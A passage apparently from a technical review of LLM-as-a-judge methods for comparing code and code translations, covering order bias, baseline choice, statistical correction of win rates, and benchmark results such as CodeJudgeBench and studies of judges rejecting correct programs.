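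The swap rule adds ties beyond those the judge declares, because it ignores how confident the judge was. Suppose that with A first the judge gives A a probability of 0.90, B 0.05 and a tie 0.05, and with B first it gives A 0.45, B 0.50 and a tie 0.05. The rule records a tie because the likeliest verdict changed. Wang, Song and colleagues instead add the probabilities from the two orders, which gives A 1.35, B 0.55 and a tie 0.10, so A wins. This reduced violations in sets of four to 2.8% for GPT-4o and 1.9% for Llama-3.1-70B. Agreement with human-checked labels improved much less, from 78.7% to 81.5% for GPT-4o and from 80.4% to 81.6% for Llama-3.1-70B. Some of that rise may come simply from having fewer ties, because the measure counts a tie as wrong whenever the label is a win for either side.

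### Choosing the baseline

Pairwise verdicts can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. This can't happen with one candidate and one baseline, but it becomes a problem when a team ranks several candidates by their win rates against the same baseline. The ranking assumes that a candidate with a higher win rate would also win a direct comparison.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this assumption on four groups of three models, using AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions for chatbots. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive on 4% to 8% of instructions, most often in the group whose models were closest in quality. GPT-3.5's verdicts were non-transitive on 21% to 23% of instructions in every group. When the researchers averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over the whole set and both answer orders, no cycles remained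 among 20 models, but the ranking still changed with the baseline.

Win rates may disagree in size without forming a cycle. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn paired comparisons into a ranking, each competitor has a strength, and the odds of a win depend only on the difference in strength. Suppose translator X beats the baseline on 70% of programs (odds of 7 to 3) and translator Y beats it on 60% (odds of 3 to 2). The model predicts that X beats Y at odds of 14 to 9, or on 61% of programs. If X wins only 50% in a direct comparison, the win rates against the baseline overstated its lead over Y. Xu and colleagues compared every language model with every other and fitted the Bradley–Terry model to all the results. This raised the rank correlation with human votes to 0.86, from 0.82 with a single baseline.

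The baseline's strength also affects how well win rates against it separate two candidates. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) used each of 22 models as the baseline ("anchor" in the paper) for the other 21. Five judges compared all pairs of models on 750 prompts, about 866,000 comparisons in total. The paper measured how closely the ranking from each baseline matched the ranking from all pairs. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the rank correlation was 0.96 for the best baseline, the mid-table model Gemma 3 27B, and 0.82 for the worst, o3, which was also the strongest model in the set. Very weak baselines also did badly.

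A prompt is informative about two candidates only if they get different verdicts against the baseline. The strongest model beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so with it as the baseline, those prompts can't be used to compare its opponents with one another. Averaged over all pairs of candidates, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the baseline and 61% with o3 Mini, the best baseline on this measure.

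The lower the share of informative prompts, the more prompts an evaluation needs in total. If one candidate does better than another on 55% of the informative prompts, a one-sided test with 80% power needs 617 such prompts to detect the difference. That requires 1,012 prompts in total with o3 Mini as the baseline and 1,372 with o3, but the benchmark has only 750.

For C-to-Rust translation, C2Rust can be too strong or too weak a baseline, depending on the judge's prompt. Its output passes nearly all tests, so candidates could seldom do better than tie with it if the prompt asks only about behaviour. But almost any candidate would win if the prompt asks about good Rust, because C2Rust's output is full of `unsafe` code. In both cases, win rates against C2Rust would be of little use for deciding which of two newer translators is better.

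Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against a shared baseline where a direct comparison is possible. With up to three systems, comparing all pairs takes no more judge calls than comparing each with an outside baseline. A team that only wants to know whether its new translator beats last year's can compare the two directly. For ranking more systems, they recommend a baseline from the middle of the field. They found that even ten prompts were enough to identify the least informative baselines.

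### Whether errors average out

Judges make mistakes on single pairs, but one might hope that the mistakes cancel over hundreds of them. To test this, leave ties aside for the moment and define four quantities:

- w is the true win rate, the share of programs on which the candidate is truly better;
- s is the chance that a truly better candidate wins;
- t is the chance that a truly better baseline wins;
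- p is the observed win rate.

The candidate collects deserved wins on a share ws of the programs. It also collects undeserved wins, on programs where the baseline is better but the judge misses it, and their share is (1 − w)(1 − t). On average, then,

p = ws + (1 − w)(1 − t)

Collecting the terms in w gives p = w(s + t − 1) + (1 − t), and solving for w gives

w = (p + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators*, derive this formula for comparisons between two text generators. Rogan and Gladen published the same correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

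If the observed win rate p is 0.62 over 400 programs and the judge has s = t = 0.8, the corrected win rate is w = 0.42/0.6 = 0.70. For a second judge with s = 0.9 and t = 0.7, w = 0.32/0.6 = 0.53. Both judges are right about 80% of the time, but the corrected win rates differ by 0.17. The correction also widens the interval, because it divides the margin by s + t − 1. The margin of ±0.05 on p becomes ±0.08 on w. With the second judge, the interval therefore runs from 0.45 to 0.61 and includes 0.5, so the candidate may be no better than the baseline.

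The observed win rate for several true values shows the difference between the two judges:

| True win rate w | Observed p if s = t = 0.8 | Observed p if s = 0.9, t = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

When the errors fall equally on both sides, the observed win rate moves towards 0.5 but stays on the correct side of it, so enough pairs will show which translator is better, though not by how much. With the judge that leans towards the candidate, the observed win rate can fall on the wrong side of 0.5. A candidate that is truly better on 40% of programs gets an observed win rate of 0.54.

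When two translators are equally good, the biased judge gives one of them an average win rate of 0.60. The 95% interval is 0.55 to 0.65 with 400 programs and 0.59 to 0.61 with 10,000. Adding programs reduces the noise but not the bias, so the evidence for the false conclusion that one translator is better looks stronger. The swap rule helps only if the bias comes from the order of the translations, because a judge that prefers one translator's style will prefer it in both positions.

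The formula can easily include ties that the judge declares if s and t are average scores in which a tie counts as half. True ties are harder to include because they form a third group of programs with its own error rate. In the earlier example, where the candidate is correct on 90% of programs and the baseline on 80%, the two tie on behaviour for 74% of programs. The candidate alone is correct on 18% and the baseline alone on 8%, so the true win rate is 0.55.

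Suppose that a judge never errs when exactly one translation is correct, but must choose on the tied programs and picks the candidate 60% of the time for its style. The observed win rate is 0.18 + 0.74 × 0.6 = 0.62. If the two translators swap error rates, making the candidate the worse one, its win rate is still 0.08 + 0.74 × 0.6 = 0.52. A judge with perfect accuracy on the pairs that differ can therefore rank the worse translator higher. This is a strong reason to allow ties in a prompt about behaviour, and to check how the judge handles pairs in which both translations are correct.

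### Estimating s and t from labelled pairs

To estimate s and t, a team draws a random sample of its pairs and labels which translation in each is better, for instance by running both against the source program. The estimate of s is the share of pairs with a better candidate in which the judge picks the candidate, and the estimate of t is the share of pairs with a better baseline in which it picks the baseline. If the candidate is better in 107 of 200 labelled pairs and the judge picks it in 96 of those 107, the estimate of s is about 0.9.

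These estimates have errors of their own, and the interval for w has to include them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for this. In the notation used here, with m₁ labelled pairs in which the candidate is better and m₀ in which the baseline is, the variance of the corrected win rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + w² s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − w)² t(1 − t)/m₀] / (s + t − 1)²

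The first term shrinks as the judge compares more pairs, but the other two shrink only with more labels. Gao and colleagues also estimate the uncertainty in w, but with a Bayesian method. They draw thousands of plausible values for p, s and t, compute w from each draw, and use the spread of the results.

Lee and colleagues tested their correction on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous chatbots. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same comparisons, and the correction used 10% of the human votes to estimate its error rates. The correction reduced the bias in the win rates of all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. The intervals were wide, with margins between about ±0.09 and ±0.13.

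Given margins like these, the judge may not be worth using, since the labelled pairs alone already give an estimate of w. Lee and colleagues derived the condition under which the corrected judge is more precise than counting the labels, assuming unlimited judged pairs. If s and t are equal, both must exceed about 0.85. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier set.

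A team doesn't have to choose between the two, because a single statistical model can use the labels both to measure the judge and as direct evidence about w. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, do this with maximum likelihood, which looks for the values of w, s and t that together make all the observed labels and verdicts most probable. Their variance formulas and the one above give these margins for the example with s = 0.9, t = 0.7 and w = 0.53:

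| Evidence used | 95% margin on w |
|---|---|
| 400 judged pairs, with s and t known exactly | ±0.08 |
| 400 judged pairs, with s and t estimated from 200 labels | ±0.12 |
| Unlimited judged pairs, with s and t estimated from 200 labels | ±0.09 |
| The 200 labels alone | ±0.07 |
| 200 labels and 400 judged pairs, joint likelihood | ±0.06 |
| The same, with s and t known exactly | ±0.05 |

With this judge, 400 automatic verdicts improve on 200 labels only slightly. The last two rows also show that knowing s and t more precisely would help little.

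Shen and colleagues use the labelled pairs to compute a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates, then restrict the likelihood fit to those ranges. This stops a small sample from producing absurd error rates. On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the constraints reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. A version that fits separate error rates for high-confidence and low-confidence verdicts reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. The experiments estimated failure rates, but estimating a win rate has the same structure, with "the candidate is truly better" in place of "the answer is a failure". If a range excludes the true error rate, the estimate is biased, and more data won't correct it.

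Measuring s and t once and reusing them for every later translator saves work, but it can make the estimated win rate badly wrong. In the example with p = 0.62, a team that assumes s = t = 0.8 when the true values are 0.9 and 0.7 reports a win rate of 0.70 instead of 0.53. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the error from reusing s and t grows as s + t − 1 shrinks, because the formula divides by it.

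The paper's real example uses pointwise verdicts on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 5 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but it appeared 13 points less accurate in the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large. Correcting the verdicts with the same error rates for both models widened this apparent deficit to 33 points, with an interval that firmly excluded zero. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, so no single pair of error rates fitted both models. A judge of code could likewise have different error rates for a new translator that writes in a different style from the old one, so the new translator's pairs need their own labels.

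## How often judges pick the correct program without a reference

On contest problems, the best judges of 2025 picked the correct program from a pair about 80% of the time without a reference implementation, while models that answered without extended reasoning did little better than guessing. Judges from 2026 make far fewer mistakes on the short programs researchers have tested them on. Nearly all of this evidence comes from generated code rather than translations.

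### One right answer and one wrong one

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, collected 5,352 pairs of answers in which exactly one answer is correct. They started from 1,055 problems published on programming-contest sites between May 2023 and April 2025, and set three kinds of task:

- **Code generation** (2,103 pairs): the judge sees the problem and two programs.
- **Code repair** (2,409 pairs): it also sees a program that failed, with the error message, and chooses between two attempts to fix it.
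- **Test generation** (840 pairs): it sees the problem and two test cases, each consisting of an input and a claimed output.

Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered each problem several times. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, and a test case counted as correct if its output matched the known output. The researchers then randomly drew one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model. They dropped problems on which a model's answers were all correct or all wrong.

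The 26 judges had to name a winner, and the prompt for general-purpose models told them to write their own solution first. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The accuracy is the average over the two, so a judge that always picks the first answer scores 50%. These are the results for some of the strongest and weakest judges:

| Judge | Reasoning model | Code generation | Code repair | Test generation |
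|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 82% | 85% | 79% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | yes | 79% | 83% | 77% |
| QwQ-32B | yes | 77% | 78% | 74% |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 71% | 72% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 58% | 66% | 53% |
| Self-Taught 70B | no | 57% | 60% | 52% |
| AceCodeRM-7B | no | 54% | 46% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | no | 53% | 55% | 51% |

On code generation, all 17 reasoning models, which write out a long analysis before they answer, scored between 64% and 82%, while the nine other judges scored between 53% and 59%. Size and special training mattered less. Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat Self-Taught, a 70-billion-parameter model trained specifically for judging, on all three tasks.

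Accuracy changed by up to 14 points depending on the order of the answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on every task when the correct answer came second, and Gemini 2.5 Pro varied least. The averages don't show how many verdicts flipped, but they do limit the possible range. A judge that averages 82% accuracy over both orders must be right in both orders on at least 64% of pairs (2 × 0.82 − 1) and at most 82%. Up to 36% of its comparisons could therefore end as ties under the swap rule.

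Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the code. Twelve judges that saw only the code averaged 79% on pairs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 69% on pairs from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 62% on pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro. One likely reason is that a stronger model solves the easy problems every time, so the benchmark drops them and keeps the ones where its mistakes are harder to see. The same could happen with translated code, so a judge may become less accurate as translators improve.

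### What the choice of pairs hides

Jiang and colleagues report accuracy separately for easy, medium and hard pairs, where a hard pair is one that many of the top-performing judges got wrong. On hard code-generation pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62%, and 21 of the 26 judges scored below 50%, which is worse than guessing. These scores are low partly because of how hard pairs were defined.

If three judges each have an 80% chance of being right on any pair, and their errors are independent, all three will be right on about 51% of pairs, exactly two on 38%, and one or none on 10%. If we call these groups easy, medium and hard, average accuracy is 100%, 67% and 31%, even though all the pairs are equally difficult.

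Selection probably doesn't fully explain the low scores on the hard pairs, because weak judges also fell below 50%. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which was probably not among the top performers used to define the groups, scored 43%. Some wrong answers apparently look right to many models, and a panel of judges won't correct mistakes that its members share.

The other limit of CodeJudgeBench is that every pair has exactly one correct program. In the earlier example, where the candidate is correct on 90% of programs and the baseline on 80%, only 26% of pairs are like this. The benchmark doesn't measure how a judge handles the remaining pairs, in which both programs are correct or both are wrong.

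How a judge handles tied pairs can affect the win rate more than its accuracy on the other pairs. In that example, if a judge splits the tied pairs evenly, the observed win rate is 0.53 with 82% accuracy on the other pairs and 0.50 with 53% accuracy, a difference of about 0.03 between the best judge and the worst. The judge that preferred the candidate's style on tied pairs raised the win rate by 0.07.

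Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so the benchmark also can't show whether a judge favours one translator's style. An accuracy of 82% on CodeJudgeBench therefore can't replace measuring s and t on a team's own pairs.

Choosing the best of several programs is harder than choosing between two. Jiang and colleagues drew five answers to each code-generation problem and counted a success only if the judge preferred a correct answer to every wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 82% of cases for code by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 90% on single pairs, but in only 42% for its own code, compared with 70% on single pairs. No judge scored above 44% on the Gemini code.

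### Why comparing beat scoring

Jiang and colleagues also had ten of the judges score each program separately from 1 to 5 and took the higher score as the choice. About half the pairs tied:

| Judge | Correct program scored higher | Wrong program scored higher | Tie | Accuracy with ties counted as half | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 46% | 7% | 47% | 69% | 77% |
| Qwen3-14B | 46% | 8% | 47% | 69% | 72% |
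| Qwen3-32B | 39% | 11% | 49% | 64% | 75% |
| DeepCoder-14B | 27% | 17% | 56% | 55% | 66% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21% | 31% | 47% | 45% | 67% |

The researchers attribute the ties to the lack of a direct comparison. A judge that sees only one program and finds no fault in it has no reason to score it below 5. When a judge sees two programs that give different answers to the same problem, the difference shows that at least one must be wrong. Counting a tie as half a success narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

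Part of the advantage comes from the benchmark's design, though, because a tie is never the right answer. When QwQ-32B gave the two programs different scores, it was right 86% of the time, although those pairs were probably easier. The result supports pairwise comparison for finding the correct program in a mixed pair, but it doesn't show that forced choices give a better win rate.

Breaking the verdict into smaller questions made ties even more common. In *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?*, Aly, Assaf and Kobti (2026) ran an existing method for checking factual claims on CodeJudgeBench pairs. One agent forms an opinion of a program, a second turns the opinion into separate claims, and a third checks each claim without seeing the first agent's reasoning. The program with more surviving claims wins. With Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, the method picked the correct program in 21%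 of comparisons, while asking the same models directly for a verdict gave 73%. In most comparisons the system asked identical questions about both programs, and the checker agreed with 81% of all claims.

*DevBench* (2026), a code completion benchmark, cites Gemini 2.5 Flash's score of 74.66 on CodeJudgeBench as a reason for choosing it as judge. That score is a pairwise accuracy, averaged over tasks that include test generation, whereas *DevBench* has the judge score completions one at a time to avoid order effects. The 74.66 is therefore weak evidence of how well the model scores single completions. *DevBench*'s own check on 450 completions supports the choice better, because the judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with human scores.

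On average, the 12 judges were slightly more accurate when they saw more of each answer. Their accuracy on code generation was 71.4% with the model's full response, 70.3% with the code and its comments, and 69.3% with the comments removed. Eleven of the 12 did better with the full response than with the code alone, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest, did slightly worse. The judge can learn from an explanation which algorithm the program is supposed to implement, and this may make a wrong algorithm easier to recognise. An explanation may also mislead the judge. The conference version, *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), reports that misleading comments and changed variable names shifted the verdicts of all the models.

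### Judging one program at a time

Older judges were much worse at deciding whether a single program is correct. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* compared the yes-or-no verdicts of eight models with test results for 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions. The judges saw a description of the function and its signature, but no reference. These are the figures for the best judge, GPT-4-turbo, and the smallest one:

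| Judge | Language | Correct functions accepted | Wrong functions accepted | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | Java | 72% | 50% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Python | 46% | 35% | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | Java | 82% | 79% | 0.03 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. DeepSeek Coder accepts 82% of correct functions, but it also accepts nearly as many wrong ones.

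We can roughly estimate pairwise accuracy from such figures. Suppose GPT-4-turbo judges one correct and one wrong Java function separately, and its errors on them are independent. It accepts only the correct one with probability 0.72 × 0.50 = 0.36 and only the wrong one with probability 0.28 × 0.50 = 0.14. In the other half of cases, it accepts both or rejects both. If we count each of these ties as half correct, its pairwise accuracy is 61%.

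The researchers read a sample of the errors from all eight judges. When a judge accepted wrong code, the cause was a missed bug in 37% of cases, missing information about other code that the function needed in 32%, and an ambiguous description in 27%. A source program would mostly remove the ambiguity. When a judge rejected correct code, the most common cause (33%) was a hallucination, such as criticism of a statement that didn't appear in the function.

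They also measured whether judges favour their own code. Their bias coefficient is the share of functions the judge accepts minus the share that pass the tests, so a positive value means the judge accepts too many. For Java, GPT-4-turbo's coefficient was 0.41 on its own functions, 0.19 to 0.35 on other models' functions, and −0.47 on human-written ones. The difference between its own code and other models' code was statistically significant but negligible in size, and the other seven judges showed no significant difference.

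The coefficient for human code exaggerates any prejudice against it. All the human functions pass the tests, because the researchers had removed the problems where they failed, so the coefficient can't rise above 0. A judge that accepts 72% of correct functions and 50% of wrong ones, whoever wrote them, gets −0.28 on a set of correct functions and 0.50 on a set of wrong ones. Some gap remains, since −0.47 means that GPT-4-turbo accepted only 53% of the human functions. Difficulty may account for part of this gap, because the human functions include solutions to problems that the models failed to solve.

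### Correct code that judges reject

Later models accept few wrong programs, and their main error is to reject correct ones. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a correct and a buggy program for each of more than 700 short Python tasks. The models judged, one program at a time, whether each met the written requirement. GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct programs on the HumanEval benchmark and 36% on MBPP. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a corrected program after a "no", these figures rose to 73% and 88%.

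In nearly half of the false rejections, the model claimed a logic error, often without giving an input that would trigger it. In another 14%, it added a requirement that the task didn't contain. Jin and Chen ran both the original program and the model's proposed fix, and overruled the rejection if the two behaved alike or only the fix failed. On HumanEval, this cut the average false rejection rate from 55% to 16%, but it requires executable code and tests.

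In November 2026, Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment with six newer models, among them GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Farrag also checked the labels. The released tests for MBPP never ran their own assertions, and its 533 pairs cover only 91 different tasks, so one wrong label could count several times. Even after an audit with stronger tests, 79 of the remaining "correct" programs turned out to be defective. The share of supposedly correct programs that the judges rejected depends heavily on these corrections:

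| Models and labels | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's six models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's six models, audited labels, with Java added | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| The same, after individual checks of disputed programs | 3.7% | 5.9% |

On the corrected labels, the models accepted about 1% of the buggy programs. The last row may be slightly too favourable, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a judge had rejected. The drop between the first two rows isn't all due to better models, since the settings also changed. Within one family, though, the stronger model did do better. With the longest prompt and audited labels, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of correct programs and Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%.

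The Java programs in this study are translations of the Python solutions to HumanEval. The judges compared each translation with the written requirement, without seeing the Python. With the verdict-only prompt, they rejected 14.5% of the translations and 5.5% of the Python originals. Many of these rejections were justified. One round of checks found 39 more defective programs, 28 of them Java translations, often with faults such as integer overflow or wrong remainders for negative numbers. Python's integers don't overflow, and −7 % 3 is 2 in Python but −1 in Java. The translations had passed their tests, so a judge that found such a fault was initially marked wrong.

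*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) found the same imbalance in Verilog, a language for designing digital circuits. Twelve models judged 114 pairs of modules, one correct and one buggy, but saw only one module at a time. Claude Haiku 5.5 classified 97.4% of the modules correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.9%. Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules.

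Asking for reasons reduced false rejections in Mahmud's experiments but not in Jin and Chen's, probably because their prompts order the output differently. Jin and Chen's prompts ask for the verdict first and the explanation afterwards, when it can no longer change the verdict. Mahmud moved the reason before the verdict, which raised the accuracy of three weaker models by 8 points on average. Telling the models to trace the logic step by step didn't help while the verdict still came first. Both changes together raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%. Taking the majority of five answers from the same model didn't help, because all five were identical for over 90% of the items.

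Mahmud then showed the two modules side by side. Most models picked the correct one more reliably than they had classified the modules separately, and Gemini 3.1 Pro picked it in both orders on 98% of pairs. This is the best pairwise result here from a 2026 model, but the task may be easier than CodeJudgeBench. Most of the buggy modules came from Qwen2.5-Coder, an older model whose mistakes may be easy to spot. The correct ones are the benchmarks' own reference solutions, so a judge could sometimes recognise them by their style.

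Judges also need the full specification. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) at first gave its four judges only an identifier for each problem. Adding the problem statement changed the ranking of the judges on the same 517 attempts. Leaving out part of the source program for a translation, such as a function it calls, could have a similar effect.

### Small changes to correct code

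Changing one detail of a program can test whether a judge understands it or only finds it plausible. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge* took 332 correct functions that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had both accepted and made two altered versions of each, a mutant with one small bug and a harmless rewrite (for instance, with a `for` loop turned into a `while` loop). Both models rejected at least 88% of the mutants. But GPT-4-turbo also rejected 21% of the harmless rewrites in Java and 36% in Python, and GPT-3.5-turbo rejected about half. The judges would therefore have rejected some of the mutants even if the change had been harmless.

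Fedrushkov, He and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic vs. Structural Signals*, reached a different result on HumanEval-X, a set of programming problems in several languages. Their judges, especially the larger ones, did well on code written by models but failed to distinguish correct solutions from minimally mutated ones. A second method did the reverse. It doesn't ask the model for an opinion, but adds up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the program's tokens:

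log P(code | task) = Σ log P(token | task, earlier tokens)

This score consistently separated the correct solutions from their mutants, but it was weaker on generated code. These judges may have missed mutants that GPT-4-turbo caught because Fedrushkov and colleagues asked for a quality score, and two nearly identical programs can easily get the same score.

Mutants are also easier to catch than real bugs. On the 42 designs for which Mahmud had both, the 12 models missed the real bug in 28 of 504 cases and the mutant in 9 of 504. A mutation changes one visible token, while a model's own mistake is surrounded by code that is consistent with it. Good results on mutants therefore don't guarantee good results on translations.

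A more basic limitation of using token probabilities to compare translators is that length and familiar phrasing can outweigh a bug. When two programs differ in one token, the difference in their scores comes from that token and its effect on the probabilities of later tokens, but two independent translations differ almost everywhere. For `largest`, the score would probably favour translation A, which is idiomatic but unfaithful.

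## Evidence from judges of translated code

Few studies have tested judges on translations. In the fullest test, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared model judges with human raters on 50 translation tasks. The best judges' scores for single translations followed the human ratings closely, but their pairwise verdicts matched the ratings at most 65% of the time. They also conclude that pairwise verdicts often change when the two translations swap places, but their figures for this contradict their accuracy figures. Other evidence comes from IBM's work on COBOL, a study of security flaws and a handful of papers from 2026.

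### Scores that follow human ratings

The 50 tasks covered Java, Python, C and C++. For each task, three models drawn at random from a pool of 12 each wrote a translation, for a total of 150. The pool contained open code models from 2023 and 2024 with 1.3 to 34 billion parameters, so their errors are probably cruder than those of a current translator.

Two people rated every translation from 1 to 5 on its consistency with the source program and on its readability and idiomatic usage, and then gave an overall score. The average of their overall scores is the standard for the judges. The raters also had a reference solution in front of them, while the judges saw only the source program, the translation and, in most cases, the two criteria. These are the correlations with the human scores for some of the methods:

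| Method | Uses the reference | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| BatchEval (GPT-4o) | no | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o, single prompt | no | 0.79 |
| G-Eval (GPT-4o) | no | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5, single prompt | no | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, single prompt | no | 0.46 |
| Prometheus 2, trained for judging | no | 0.39 |
| ChrF++ | yes | 0.34 |
| BLEU | yes | 0.28 |
| Auto-J, trained for judging | no | 0.14 |

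G-Eval averages 20 scores sampled from GPT-4o, and BatchEval has GPT-4o score the translations five times in batches of ten. Neither did much better than a single prompt. The top three methods clearly beat ChrF++, the best similarity metric, but their order is uncertain because, with 150 translations, the 95% interval for BatchEval runs from about 0.75 to 0.86.

Wang and colleagues call the best judges near-human, and the two human raters' scores correlated at 0.86. That comparison slightly favors the judges, because the study compares their scores with the average of the two raters' scores, which is less noisy than one rater's score. A third person who agreed with each rater as well as they agreed with each other would correlate with their average at 0.86/√((1 + 0.86)/2), or about 0.89.

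On translations, the four methods that use large models had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.91 with one another, but only 0.62 to 0.74 with the human scores. Three of the four use GPT-4o, which explains some of their agreement, but the fourth, which uses DeepSeek-V2.5, also correlated with each of the others at 0.83 or more. The judges seem to share tendencies that the human raters don't, and averaging several judges wouldn't remove them.

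The researchers attribute the poor results of similarity metrics to models' tendency to copy the original statement by statement with small adjustments, so a valid translation can look little like the Rosetta Code reference. The gap between 0.81 and 0.34 therefore partly reflects the dataset, and similarity metrics would presumably do better with references that follow the source program closely. On the study's code-generation tasks, where a good answer must call particular functions with the right arguments, the best metric reached 0.66 and the best judge 0.69.

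### A random-number generator in C and Python

One example in the paper illustrates what these scores measure. The source program is a C program that generates numbers by squaring a seed and keeping some of the middle digits. Its core is equivalent to this:

```c
long long seed = 675248;
long long next(void) {
    return seed = seed * seed / 1000 % 1000000;
}
```

The translation into Python uses the standard library instead:

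```python
seed = 675248
for _ in range(5):
    print(random.randint(0, 1000000))
```

The C program prints the same five numbers on every run, including 959861, 333139 and 981593. The Python program never uses its `seed` variable, so its numbers change from run to run.

GPT-4o detected that the Python code had dropped the original algorithm. It gave the translation 2 for consistency, 3 for readability and 3 overall. It did not detect a smaller range error. The C program's numbers stop at 999,999, but `randint(0, 1000000)` can also return 1,000,000.

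The human raters' average was 3.25, so Wang and colleagues count this case as a success for the judge. But the translation gives the wrong output on practically every run, and both the people and the judge placed it at or above the middle of the scale. GPT-4o also justified its readability score partly by saying that the code doesn't reproduce the C program's behaviour, so it didn't keep the two criteria separate. A high correlation with ratings like these is good evidence that a judge shares people's view of overall quality, but weak evidence that it can tell faithful translations from unfaithful ones.

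### Pairwise accuracy on the same translations

The three translations of each program form three pairs. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, for a total of 300 comparisons, and could choose either translation or declare a draw. The right answer was a draw if the translations' average human scores were less than half a point apart, and otherwise the translation with the higher average. The researchers picked this threshold so that about a third of the pairs would be draws. Random guessing among the three answers scores 33%.

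BatchEval was right in 65.3% of comparisons, G-Eval in 64.7%, GPT-4o with a single prompt in 57.3% and DeepSeek-V2.5 in 51.0%. All the other judges scored below 45%. Wang and colleagues describe these results as disappointing and advise developers to score translations one at a time.

A rough calculation suggests that an accuracy of 65% and a correlation of 0.81 are closer than they look. Suppose that, over many pairs of translations, the difference in human scores and the difference in a judge's scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8. If the people and the judge each call the closest third of pairs a draw, they would agree on about 65% of pairs. This probably overstates how well scoring ranks two translations of the same program, because a correlation over all 150 translations partly reflects differences between easy and hard programs.

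By this estimate, BatchEval and G-Eval did about as well in pairwise comparison as their scores predicted, and GPT-4o with a single prompt did worse. G-Eval had an advantage because the researchers set its draw threshold to produce draws on about a third of the pairs, the same share as in the labels. The study therefore gives little reason to prefer scoring to comparison.

### Why the agreement figures can't be swap consistency

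The paper also reports an "agreement" for each judge, which, as the paper defines it, is swap consistency. The four best judges score between 10.7% and 21.3%, and Wang and colleagues conclude that pairwise verdicts are often inconsistent.

The published accuracies rule this reading out for three of the four. BatchEval, for example, judged 150 pairs in both orders and gave 196 correct verdicts out of 300. One correct verdict per pair would give only 150, so BatchEval must have been right in both orders, and therefore consistent, on at least 46 pairs. The reported agreement of 21.3% corresponds to only 32 pairs.

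This is the same lower bound as for the CodeJudgeBench results, 2 × accuracy − 1. Applied to the published table, the formula gives:

| Judge | Correct verdicts out of 300 | Pairs right in both orders, at least | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 172 | 22 (14.7%) | 20 (13.3%) |
| G-Eval | 194 | 44 (29.3%) | 26 (17.3%) |
| BatchEval | 196 | 46 (30.7%) | 32 (21.3%) |

The contradiction amounts to two pairs for GPT-4o, 18 for G-Eval and 14 for BatchEval. Rounding doesn't explain it, because the percentages correspond to whole numbers of verdicts. Some accuracies, such as 51.00% and 33.67%, are possible with 300 comparisons but not with 150, and every agreement figure is a whole number of pairs out of 150. For the other judges and the study's other tasks, accuracy is too low for the formula to show a contradiction.

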